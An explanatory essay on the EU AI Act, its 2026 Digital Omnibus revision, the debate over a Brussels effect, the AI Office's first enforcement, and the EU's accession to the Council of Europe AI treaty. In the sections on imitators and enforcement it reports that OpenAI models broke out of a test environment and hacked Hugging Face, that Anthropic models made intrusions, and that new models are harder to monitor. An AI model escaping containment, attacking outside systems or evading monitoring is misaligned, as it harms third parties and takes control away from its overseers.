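# The European Union between exporting AI rules and claiming digital sovereignty

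## What the AI Act requires and how it was revised in 2026

The European Union (EU) wants its rules to shape how companies build artificial intelligence (AI), and how governments regulate it, well beyond Europe. It also wants to rely less on American and Chinese technology. This second aim is called technological sovereignty, the ability to obtain and run essential technology without depending on suppliers that a foreign government can direct. "Digital sovereignty" means much the same. Strategic autonomy is the EU's wider aim of being able to act on its own in security, trade and technology. The first aim rests mostly on one law, the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission writes on its policy page, *AI Act*, that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

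The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts and proposes such laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, then amend the draft and have to agree on a single text. The Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the negotiators struck a deal in December 2023. European Sources Online dates the final votes to 13 March 2024 in Parliament and 21 May in the Council. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, while national authorities supervise most other AI.

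### From banned practices to fines

The Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for and imposes more duties for riskier uses, with almost none for a spam filter.

The AI Act bans nine practices. They include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in school. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding an abducted child or stopping a terrorist attack. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 revision added the ninth, on sexual imagery.

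The Act allows high-risk AI systems but subjects them to strict duties. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, Annex III lists sensitive uses: sorting job applications, scoring exams, rating a person's credit, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on welfare benefits, and some tasks in policing, border control and the courts. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that works as a safety component in one of those products counts as high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety assessment.

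Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and puts its name on it) must set up risk management, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a documented check against all these requirements, after which the provider signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, also found on toys and kettles. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly for biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws require them.

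The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform their workers before using the system.

Lighter transparency duties cover AI that might deceive people. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it.

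The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The 2021 draft had no such chapter, and the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025) recounts in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted legislators to add one. Providers must document their models, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, test it by attacking it, reduce any risks found and report serious incidents.

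Press reports usually quote the maximum fine for banned practices, which is 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk duties, the maximum is 3% or €15 million. For giving the authorities misleading information, it is 1% or €7.5 million. The use of worldwide turnover matters for foreign companies because it includes everything they earn outside Europe.

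### A rights law with a product-safety method

The AI Act's first article begins its list of purposes with the functioning of the internal market, which is also the Act's main legal basis. Legislators feared that each of the 27 member states would write its own AI law. The list also includes a high level of protection of health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which supports the common description of the Act as rights-based.

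The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 most directly reflects the Act's purpose of protecting rights. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must write down what they will use it for and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what specific harm those people could suffer, who will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong. They must then notify the national authority of the result. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are not covered, so a supermarket chain that uses software to sort job applicants must tell them so but need not assess the software's effect on their rights, even though the Commission itself cites unfair hiring decisions as an example of why the Act is needed.

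Smuha calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart", and the rules above fit that description. The law treats an AI system as a product that its maker can make safe before sale by meeting common requirements. European standards bodies turn those requirements into technical specifications, and the authorities presume that a provider who follows the specifications complies with the law. Lifts and medical devices have entered the European market this way for decades. The method suits rights less well, because deciding how many qualified women a hiring tool may wrongly reject is hardly an engineering question, unlike deciding how much load a lift cable must bear. The method also makes the law depend in practice on the standards being finished, and this dependence became a problem in 2025.

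### Reach beyond the Union

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if somebody uses their system's output in the EU, even if nobody sells the system there.

Suppose a French retailer pays a recruitment firm in Singapore to shortlist applicants for its shops in Lyon. The firm ranks them with software from a local developer that has never done business in Europe, then sends the rankings to the retailer. Because the retailer uses the rankings in France, the Act applies to the developer as provider and to the recruitment firm as deployer. *Recital 22* of the preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes nearly the same arrangement. It refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, which might excuse a developer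 who did not know where its rankings would be used. Article 2 does not include that word, so there is room for argument.

The duty is harder to enforce against a firm with no European office. Legal reach over such firms also differs from what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, in which companies and governments abroad adopt EU rules they are not obliged to follow.

### The pressure of 2025

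In September 2024, just over a month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report that the Commission had requested. *The Future of European Competitiveness* traced much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to its weak technology sector, and listed heavy, overlapping digital regulation among the causes. A year later Draghi called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had already asked for a two-year pause.

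The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed them, the legislators cited late standards and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Public debate focused on the standards, but Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thought the lack of national authorities mattered more. Standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could have applied without them, but it could not work without national authorities to enforce it. If Caroli is right, the governments that voted for the delay in the Council were themselves responsible for a good part of it.

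The United States also put pressure on the EU, some of it publicly. Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and laws on online platforms and digital markets, in his view, discriminated against American companies. He did not mention the AI Act's high-risk chapter in that threat.

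The claim that American pressure caused the delay is an inference. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application*, a news agency report, names the United States as one source of the pressure on the Commission. The timing also suggests a link. On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft left the AI rules' dates unchanged, and nine days later the official proposal moved them. But European companies and Draghi had wanted a delay for months, and the standards were late, so the delay can be explained without American pressure. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall largely on American companies, also kept their dates, and the Commission gained new powers over those companies. Both facts count against a strong version of the claim.

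### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In Brussels, an omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once. The Commission presented two on 19 November 2025. One, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became the July 2026 law that revised the AI Act. The other would change data, privacy and cybersecurity law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* explains. The July 2026 law enacted none of those changes.

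The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and Council kept only the fixed dates. They found it harder to agree on how the Act should treat products that already have their own safety laws. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this dispute delayed the deal past its expected date in late April. Negotiators reached the deal on 7 May 2026, according to AI Brief (2026). The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk uses.

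| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, except that generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on "nudification" and child-abuse imagery systems | none | 2 December 2026 |
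| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The revision delayed the rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for AI in products by a year. It did not delay the transparency duties, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, reminded its members that these had begun on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on the same day.

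A high-risk system that is on the market before the new start date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes its design. If one unit is sold in time, later sales of the same model are exempt too. The delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to launch a hiring or credit-scoring tool that they can keep selling, unaltered, under the old conditions. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply regardless, by 2 August 2030. The effect of the delay will depend on what regulators accept as a significant change, since software seldom goes long without being altered.

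Parliament and Council also added the ninth ban, which the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to market AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers "nudifier" apps, and also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users violate the ban only if they set out to make such material.

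The legislators loosened the Act in other places. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The legislators moved AI in machinery almost entirely out of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. More companies are now allowed to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in their systems.

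The revision, however, expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers. The Office now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the exceptions, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, where national authorities keep control. The Office's inspectors can now enter business premises in the Union, copy records and seal rooms, and companies can face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover for obstruction.

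### Simplification, retreat or lost time

The Commission insisted in November 2025 that the changes were minor adjustments, but Agence Europe noted that few people were persuaded. Parliament also described the changes in its press release as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions and its approach to risk. This description of the text is mostly fair, since the list of high-risk uses and the core duties survived.

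Civil society groups object to the gap in protection that the delay leaves. In a joint analysis presented in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several organisations argue that the Commission should have worked on guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening a negotiated compromise before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply. In their view, "simplification" became a cover for deregulation. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, gave Euronews (2025) the example of someone who is refused a loan by a biased model without knowing that a model was involved. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to that loan, but until December 2027 the Act will not require the lender to say that it used AI, or the provider to check the model for bias before selling it.

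Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, is also dissatisfied with the revision. Her Verfassungsblog essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) praises the nudification ban for fixing a specific problem but finds few other changes like it. The standards are unfinished, and because they must serve hospitals, police forces and schools alike, a standard that works for one may mean little to another. Too few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once, and only a handful of developers can say with confidence whether a model has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. She writes that a company that could not comply in 2026 because the standard it needed was not ready may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. She also denies that complicated rules protect rights, because uncertainty favours whoever can afford the most lawyers.

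Raposo somewhat understates how much the Omnibus changes. The AI Office's new powers and the move of machinery are both substantive changes. Her point about standards, though, is hard to answer. The legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, and the law itself requires guidance on overlapping product rules by 1 August 2027, but neither provision produces a standard. Parliament and Council also removed the trigger that tied the start date to readiness. If the standards are late again, they can either let the high-risk rules apply without them, which Caroli considers legally possible, or reopen the Act a second time.

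## Whether other countries and companies follow the Act

Anu Bradford first described the Brussels effect in a 2012 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review* and expanded it into a book, *The Brussels Effect*, in 2020. Her theory explains how European rules can spread through the market without the EU negotiating with other countries or threatening them.

The legal scholar Marco Almada (2025) lists the theory's five conditions in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* The first is a market large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise and powers to write and impose rules. Its rules must be strict enough that a product which meets them is legal nearly everywhere. They must also target something that cannot move away, such as European consumers, rather than capital, which can move to a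 country with lighter rules. Finally, making different versions of the product for different markets must be too costly.

If all five conditions hold, companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, which is the de facto effect. Those companies then have a reason to lobby their own governments for similar laws, so that local competitors bear the same costs. The de jure effect occurs when governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's. The GDPR is the standard example of both effects. Apple and Google extended its standards to their customers worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

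An invented example illustrates the last condition. An American company earns €10 million a year in the EU from software that scores exams. Meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties costs it €4 million a year, so it stays in the EU market. Selling the same version outside Europe would cost it €1 million a year in expenses and lost sales, because of the extra logging and human checks. Keeping a second version without them would cost €3 million a year in separate engineering, testing and support. The company therefore sells the compliant version everywhere, and a student in Texas gets the European safeguards. If an engineer then finds a way to switch the safeguards off by location for €200,000 a year, the company still complies in Europe, but the student in Texas loses them. In both cases the EU market is large enough to make compliance there worthwhile, but the company extends the safeguards abroad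 only when doing so is cheaper than keeping two versions.

A company can also decide rule by rule whether to follow the Act outside Europe. It can easily omit the CE mark and the notice to workers there, but better training data is hard to remove from a finished system.

### The forecasts

The most detailed forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, dates from August 2022, when the Act was still a draft. They thought it likely that companies would follow parts of the Act outside the EU and that other countries would adopt similar rules. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices, legal software and some worker-management tools outside the EU too, because a developer who wants two versions may have to separate them early in development and then maintain both. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems,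 whose markets are more regional. They considered the requirements for risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity likely to spread, but gave only a modest chance to labels on AI-generated content. They also thought China more likely than the United States to adopt a similar law, since it had borrowed from the EU before.

Bradford was optimistic as well. In *Digital Empires* (2023), she wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" and suggested that European firms might gain an advantage if consumers came to prefer strictly regulated AI. The political scientist Ben Crum notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) that the book never mentions ChatGPT and that Bradford finished it before the EU had settled the Act's final text. In a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford rejected the premise behind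 the later Omnibus. She blamed Europe's weakness in technology less on regulation than on its fragmented market, thin venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract talent from abroad.

Nobody can yet check the central forecast of 2022, which concerned high-risk products, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027. A company has little reason to adopt safeguards elsewhere before it has to provide them in Europe. The evidence so far therefore comes from foreign legislatures, which can copy a law before it applies, and from developers of general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025.

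### Few governments have copied it

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, looked for imitators of the Act and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, with Peru further along than both.

Canada is no longer an example of a country following the Act, because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil comes closer, with a bill that sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after industry lobbying had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and the lower house was still considering it in 2025. Peru has two AI laws that follow the European pattern and, by Bologa's count, seventeen further bills, but analysts doubt that its authorities can supervise compliance with the laws.

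South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, is the law most often called a copy of the AI Act. It borrows the words "risk" and "transparency" and has a category of "high-impact" systems, but the resemblance is mostly in vocabulary. According to Bologa's CEPA article, developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the ministry, and outside certification is optional. Unlike the AI Act, the Korean law does not ban practices such as social scoring. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the maximum under the AI Act is at least €15 million for a large company that breaches its high-risk duties. The Korean law also provides tax breaks and research money meant to build national AI companies.

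Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use and contains no fines. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore rely on guidance or existing laws. Switzerland rejected a general AI law in favour of targeted changes linked to the Council of Europe's treaty. Norway is adopting the AI Act, but this is weak evidence that the Act persuades other countries, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt the EU's single-market law in return for access to that market.

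The US federal government has moved away from AI regulation under Trump, and the American law that comes closest to imitating the EU's is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It covers high-risk systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Almada notes that American lawyers describe it as influenced by the EU. In August 2025 the state's legislators postponed its start to June 2026. China has largely taken its own approach, so the guess that Beijing would follow the EU sooner than anyone in America has not held up well.

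It is harder to tell whether California followed the Act. Its 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as the EU expects of developers whose models pose systemic risk. But California's legislators could have drawn instead on the frameworks that several developers published in 2023, before either law existed.

Crum's alternative to Bradford's theory fits this pattern better. It draws on experimentalist governance, a theory in which separate jurisdictions face the same problem, none of them knows what works, and each watches the others and borrows selectively. The EU is one of several participants and borrows from others too. Almada notes, for example, that the AI Act's definition of an AI system came from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Crum thinks AI suits this looser process because its risks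 are much less certain than those of data protection, where legislators could build on decades of privacy law. The theory's weakness is that it rules out very little, since its supporters can attribute similar laws to mutual learning and different laws to different circumstances. Still, Bradford's theory predicts that other jurisdictions will move towards the EU's rules, and it is hard to find any doing so outside Brazil, Peru and perhaps Colorado.

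Bologa argues that few countries have copied the Act because it is complex, combining product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, and because it is costly to assess a system before it earns any money. Almada adds that many countries lack the experts to apply such a law. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, observes that countries now want their own restrictions on data and their own language models, trained on their own languages. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok counts this desire for digital sovereignty among the reasons the EU has less influence over AI than it had over online services. The EU can hardly object, since it wants the same for itself, but governments that want to depend less on foreign technology may also want to depend less on foreign rules, including the EU's.

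Copying the Act may not spread the protection of fundamental rights that the EU hopes to export. The treaties let the EU legislate for its internal market but give it no general power over fundamental rights, so legislators used the product-safety method described earlier. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that this method is what other countries copy. Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for an exploding battery, but it works poorly for a practice that harms each person slightly while lowering a whole group's standing over years. A country that adopted the Act could therefore believe it had protected rights when it had mainly regulated products. Their argument also undermines Bradford's condition of strictness, because a state with full power over fundamental rights can pass stronger protections, and a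 company that complies with the AI Act would then still be breaking the law there. Brazil's drafters seem to have seen the problem, since their bill is meant to strengthen the rights side of the European model.

Bologa thought one widely reported failure might change governments' minds and make them want a ready-made law. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models days later. In response, Finland and Norway led a call, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That is a different remedy from adopting the Act at home, though a few months is little time to pass a law.

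### What companies signed and what they withheld

The de facto effect should be strongest for general-purpose models, because training one is expensive and a company would not willingly train a second for Europe. If the company tests its model for dangerous abilities because EU law requires it, people in the United States and India use the same tested model.

The main instrument is the code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral were among the first signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond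 the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that refuse must still comply with the Act, but they have to prove it some other way.

Signing the code is evidence of a Brussels effect only if the companies also changed what they do outside Europe, because they owe the duties in Europe anyway. Such a change is difficult to establish. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes how OpenAI mapped its safety, security and transparency work to the code just before enforcement began. We would expect that work to match the code equally whether the code changed OpenAI's practice or asked for what the company already did. OpenAI and Anthropic both published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the code. The EU has probably made it harder for them to drop those frameworks, which matters, though less than if it had led them to create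 the frameworks.

Products that companies delayed or withheld in Europe provide clearer evidence, and they suggest that companies do not always apply EU rules worldwide. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months after its American launch in 2023, after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its new Llama models that handle images as well as text in the EU, after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

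The AI Act did not cause these cases, although people sometimes cite them against it. The disputes concerned privacy and competition law, and the Act's duties for models had not yet begun. The cases do show that AI products are easier to divide between markets than Bradford's theory assumes. The model may be the same everywhere, but a company can delay a feature, switch it off by country or exclude Europe from a licence, all of which are equivalent to the €200,000 switch in the example.

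### The complaint that the EU legislates for others

When the Act's rules shape AI sold outside the EU, governments there may fairly ask who consented to them. A country might decide, after a proper debate, that it prefers cheaper or faster AI with fewer checks, and then find that its people can buy only AI that meets the EU's rules. Almada and Radu call this effect "soft coercion" because it works even if the EU's trading partners dislike the standards.

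Defenders of the EU, including Bradford, reply that it only sets conditions for its own market. No company has to sell there, and one that does may sell a different version at home. This is a convincing answer to companies, which have used that freedom to withhold products from the EU. It is less convincing to the citizens of a small country outside the EU, who chose neither the rules nor the company's decision to make only one version. Their government can still pass stricter rules, but it cannot easily bring back a product that nobody makes any more.

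The reply is weakest where the Act covers output used in the EU, because the Singapore developer whose rankings ended up in Lyon never decided to enter the European market. If the EU applied that provision widely, the complaint about sovereignty would be a serious one. At present, few countries have copied the Act and companies can offer many products in a separate EU version, so the EU imposes its choices on others less than its critics or admirers suppose.

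### The first enforcement test

Companies have less reason to follow a law, at home or abroad, if nobody enforces it. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that it can also interview a company's staff and that it opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

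A few weeks after the incidents, the AI Office used the powers to send leading developers its first requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not say who had received them. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic, and five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

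The Commission then asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission may lack jurisdiction over the incidents themselves. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the testing outside the Act's scope. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times called it a murky area for enforcement.

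There are decent arguments against exempting everything before release. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A provider can hardly do that if the whole period before release is exempt. The exemption also refers to testing before a model goes on the market, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the exemption may not cover it. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, although its definition of that phrase is written for planned trials and fits an escaped agent badly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among the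 Commission's new powers. No court has ruled on any of this. If the Act's strictest duties began only at release, they would miss the period in which the summer's accidents happened, and legislators would have to amend the Act.

A small staff also makes the Act harder to enforce. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, the New York Times counted about 40 in the AI safety unit, and McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38. These figures may count different things, but each amounts to a few dozen officials overseeing companies with thousands of employees. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU says the Act is powerful enough because companies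 must assess and reduce risks or face heavy fines and even bans.

On paper, the EU has enforcement powers ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In a November open letter, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use all of these powers. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used, and that the EU cannot yet verify these declarations. Regulatory capacity is one of Bradford's five conditions, and the EU is still building it for general-purpose models.

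The New York Times also found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. In Bradford's theory, by contrast, the EU acts first and alone, and its market then leads others to adopt its rules. Virkkunen has been seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, which the EU would hardly need if its market were enough to make other countries follow.

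## The Council of Europe treaty and the Commission's part in it

The EU has also tried to spread its approach to AI by treaty. On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature its Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All 27 EU countries belong to it, but it is separate from the EU and from the Council in which EU ministers vote on laws.

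Governments outside the EU have little reason to object that a treaty imposes foreign rules on them, since it binds only those that ratify it. But the Convention's wording is looser than the AI Act's, because dozens of governments with different legal systems have to accept it. The AI Act requires a company to do specific testing, documentation and logging before it sells a hiring tool. The Convention sets out what a state's laws must achieve, such as equal treatment and a way to seek redress, and largely leaves the means to the state. It has no list of high-risk uses and no fines.

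### Why the Commission negotiated for 27 countries

Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists the participants in the treaty's drafting: all 46 Council of Europe members, the EU, five observer states including the United States, Canada and Japan, and six other countries including Israel and Uruguay. China and India did not take part.

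The Commission spoke for the EU countries even though each has its own seat in the Council of Europe. The EU's founding treaties give the Union sole power to conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The AI Act consists of such rules, and member states generally may not add their own on the same subject. If Spain had accepted a treaty duty to ban a type of credit scoring that the Act allows under conditions, it would have had to break either the treaty or EU law.

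The Council authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022, when the Act was still a draft, so the Commission took part in negotiations on the treaty and the Act at the same time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which sought approval for the signature, lists the Commission's goals as compatibility with EU law, consistency with the AI Act, the quality of the treaty and its international reach. The timing helped with the first two, because for the last few months the Commission could check each clause of the treaty against a nearly final law. The Convention's drafting committee approved its text at a session of 11 to 14 March 2024, three months after the deal on the Act and in the same week as Parliament's vote on it.

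The Commission told governments that the Convention would promote key concepts of the EU's approach around the world. When its vice-president Věra Jourová signed the Convention, von der Leyen posted that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. The Convention's text is weak evidence for that claim, because both it and the Act take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, whose AI principles had included transparency and accountability since 2019. The Commission more clearly succeeded in protecting the Act from conflicting treaty obligations, since by its own account the finished treaty was fully compatible with the Act.

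### The dispute over private companies

Negotiators disagreed mainly over whether the treaty should bind private companies. The United States wanted it to cover public authorities and to let each state decide whether to extend it to business. A treaty that bound companies would probably have required a general AI law, which Congress had not passed. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the Commission was preparing to resist the exemption for companies. The Commission's goals conflicted, since insisting that the treaty bind companies would make it stronger but might drive away the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters.

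Civil society groups objected to the exemption for companies and to a broad one for national security, and in an open letter that month they urged the negotiators not to water down the text. The company exemption mattered because people turned down by an algorithm for a job or a loan are usually dealing with a company. The groups had also lost access to much of the drafting in early 2023, when the states moved it into a closed group at American request, although Data Phoenix describes 68 outside representatives as closely involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that the text was so general that countries would apply it differently.

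The compromise is in Article 3. The treaty's principles and duties apply in full to AI that public authorities use or that private companies use on their behalf. If a city hires a company to score welfare claims, the state must ensure that the risks to people's rights are repeatedly assessed and reduced. It must provide effective remedies, ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and have an independent body oversee compliance. It must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, though it need not impose one.

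The rule is looser if a bank uses the same software to score its own borrowers. The state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, but it may either apply the treaty's duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway promised to apply the duties and that Ukraine opted for other measures. It shows no declaration by the United States. The Convention does not define "appropriate", so a government might claim that voluntary company pledges are enough to comply. Other states could object in the Conference of the Parties, where the treaty's members meet, but the Conference can only recommend how to apply the treaty.

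Article 3 also excludes activities that protect national security, on the understanding that states still respect human rights law when they carry them out. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. On this point critics faulted European governments as well as the US government, because the AI Act has its own national security exemption. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

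### The terms on which the EU joined

In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission proposed that the EU join the treaty. Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of the EU approved the treaty on 21 April, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, during a ministers' session in Chișinău, Moldova.

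Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union becomes a party to the treaty, and it carries out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, such as the rules on data protection and discrimination. The EU also declares that it applies the treaty's duties to private companies. It could choose this stricter option without new legislation because the AI Act already covers those companies. The legal basis for joining this human rights treaty is the EU's power to regulate its internal market, the same power that, in Almada and Radu's view, had made the AI Act a product-safety law.

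National governments kept close control over the Commission. Each government may send a representative to the Conference of the Parties as part of the EU delegation, the Council must be involved in deciding every EU position, and the Commission must not speak on national security.

The governments also want the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. The parties will adopt the voting rules by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, so any party can block this. The others have reason to refuse, because the EU would hold a majority, 27 of 47 votes, if all twenty other signatories ratified. The UN climate convention gives the EU only as many votes as it has member states among the parties, and no member state is a party to this treaty. If the other parties refuse, the Commission is to propose that the 27 countries join alongside the Union after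 all.

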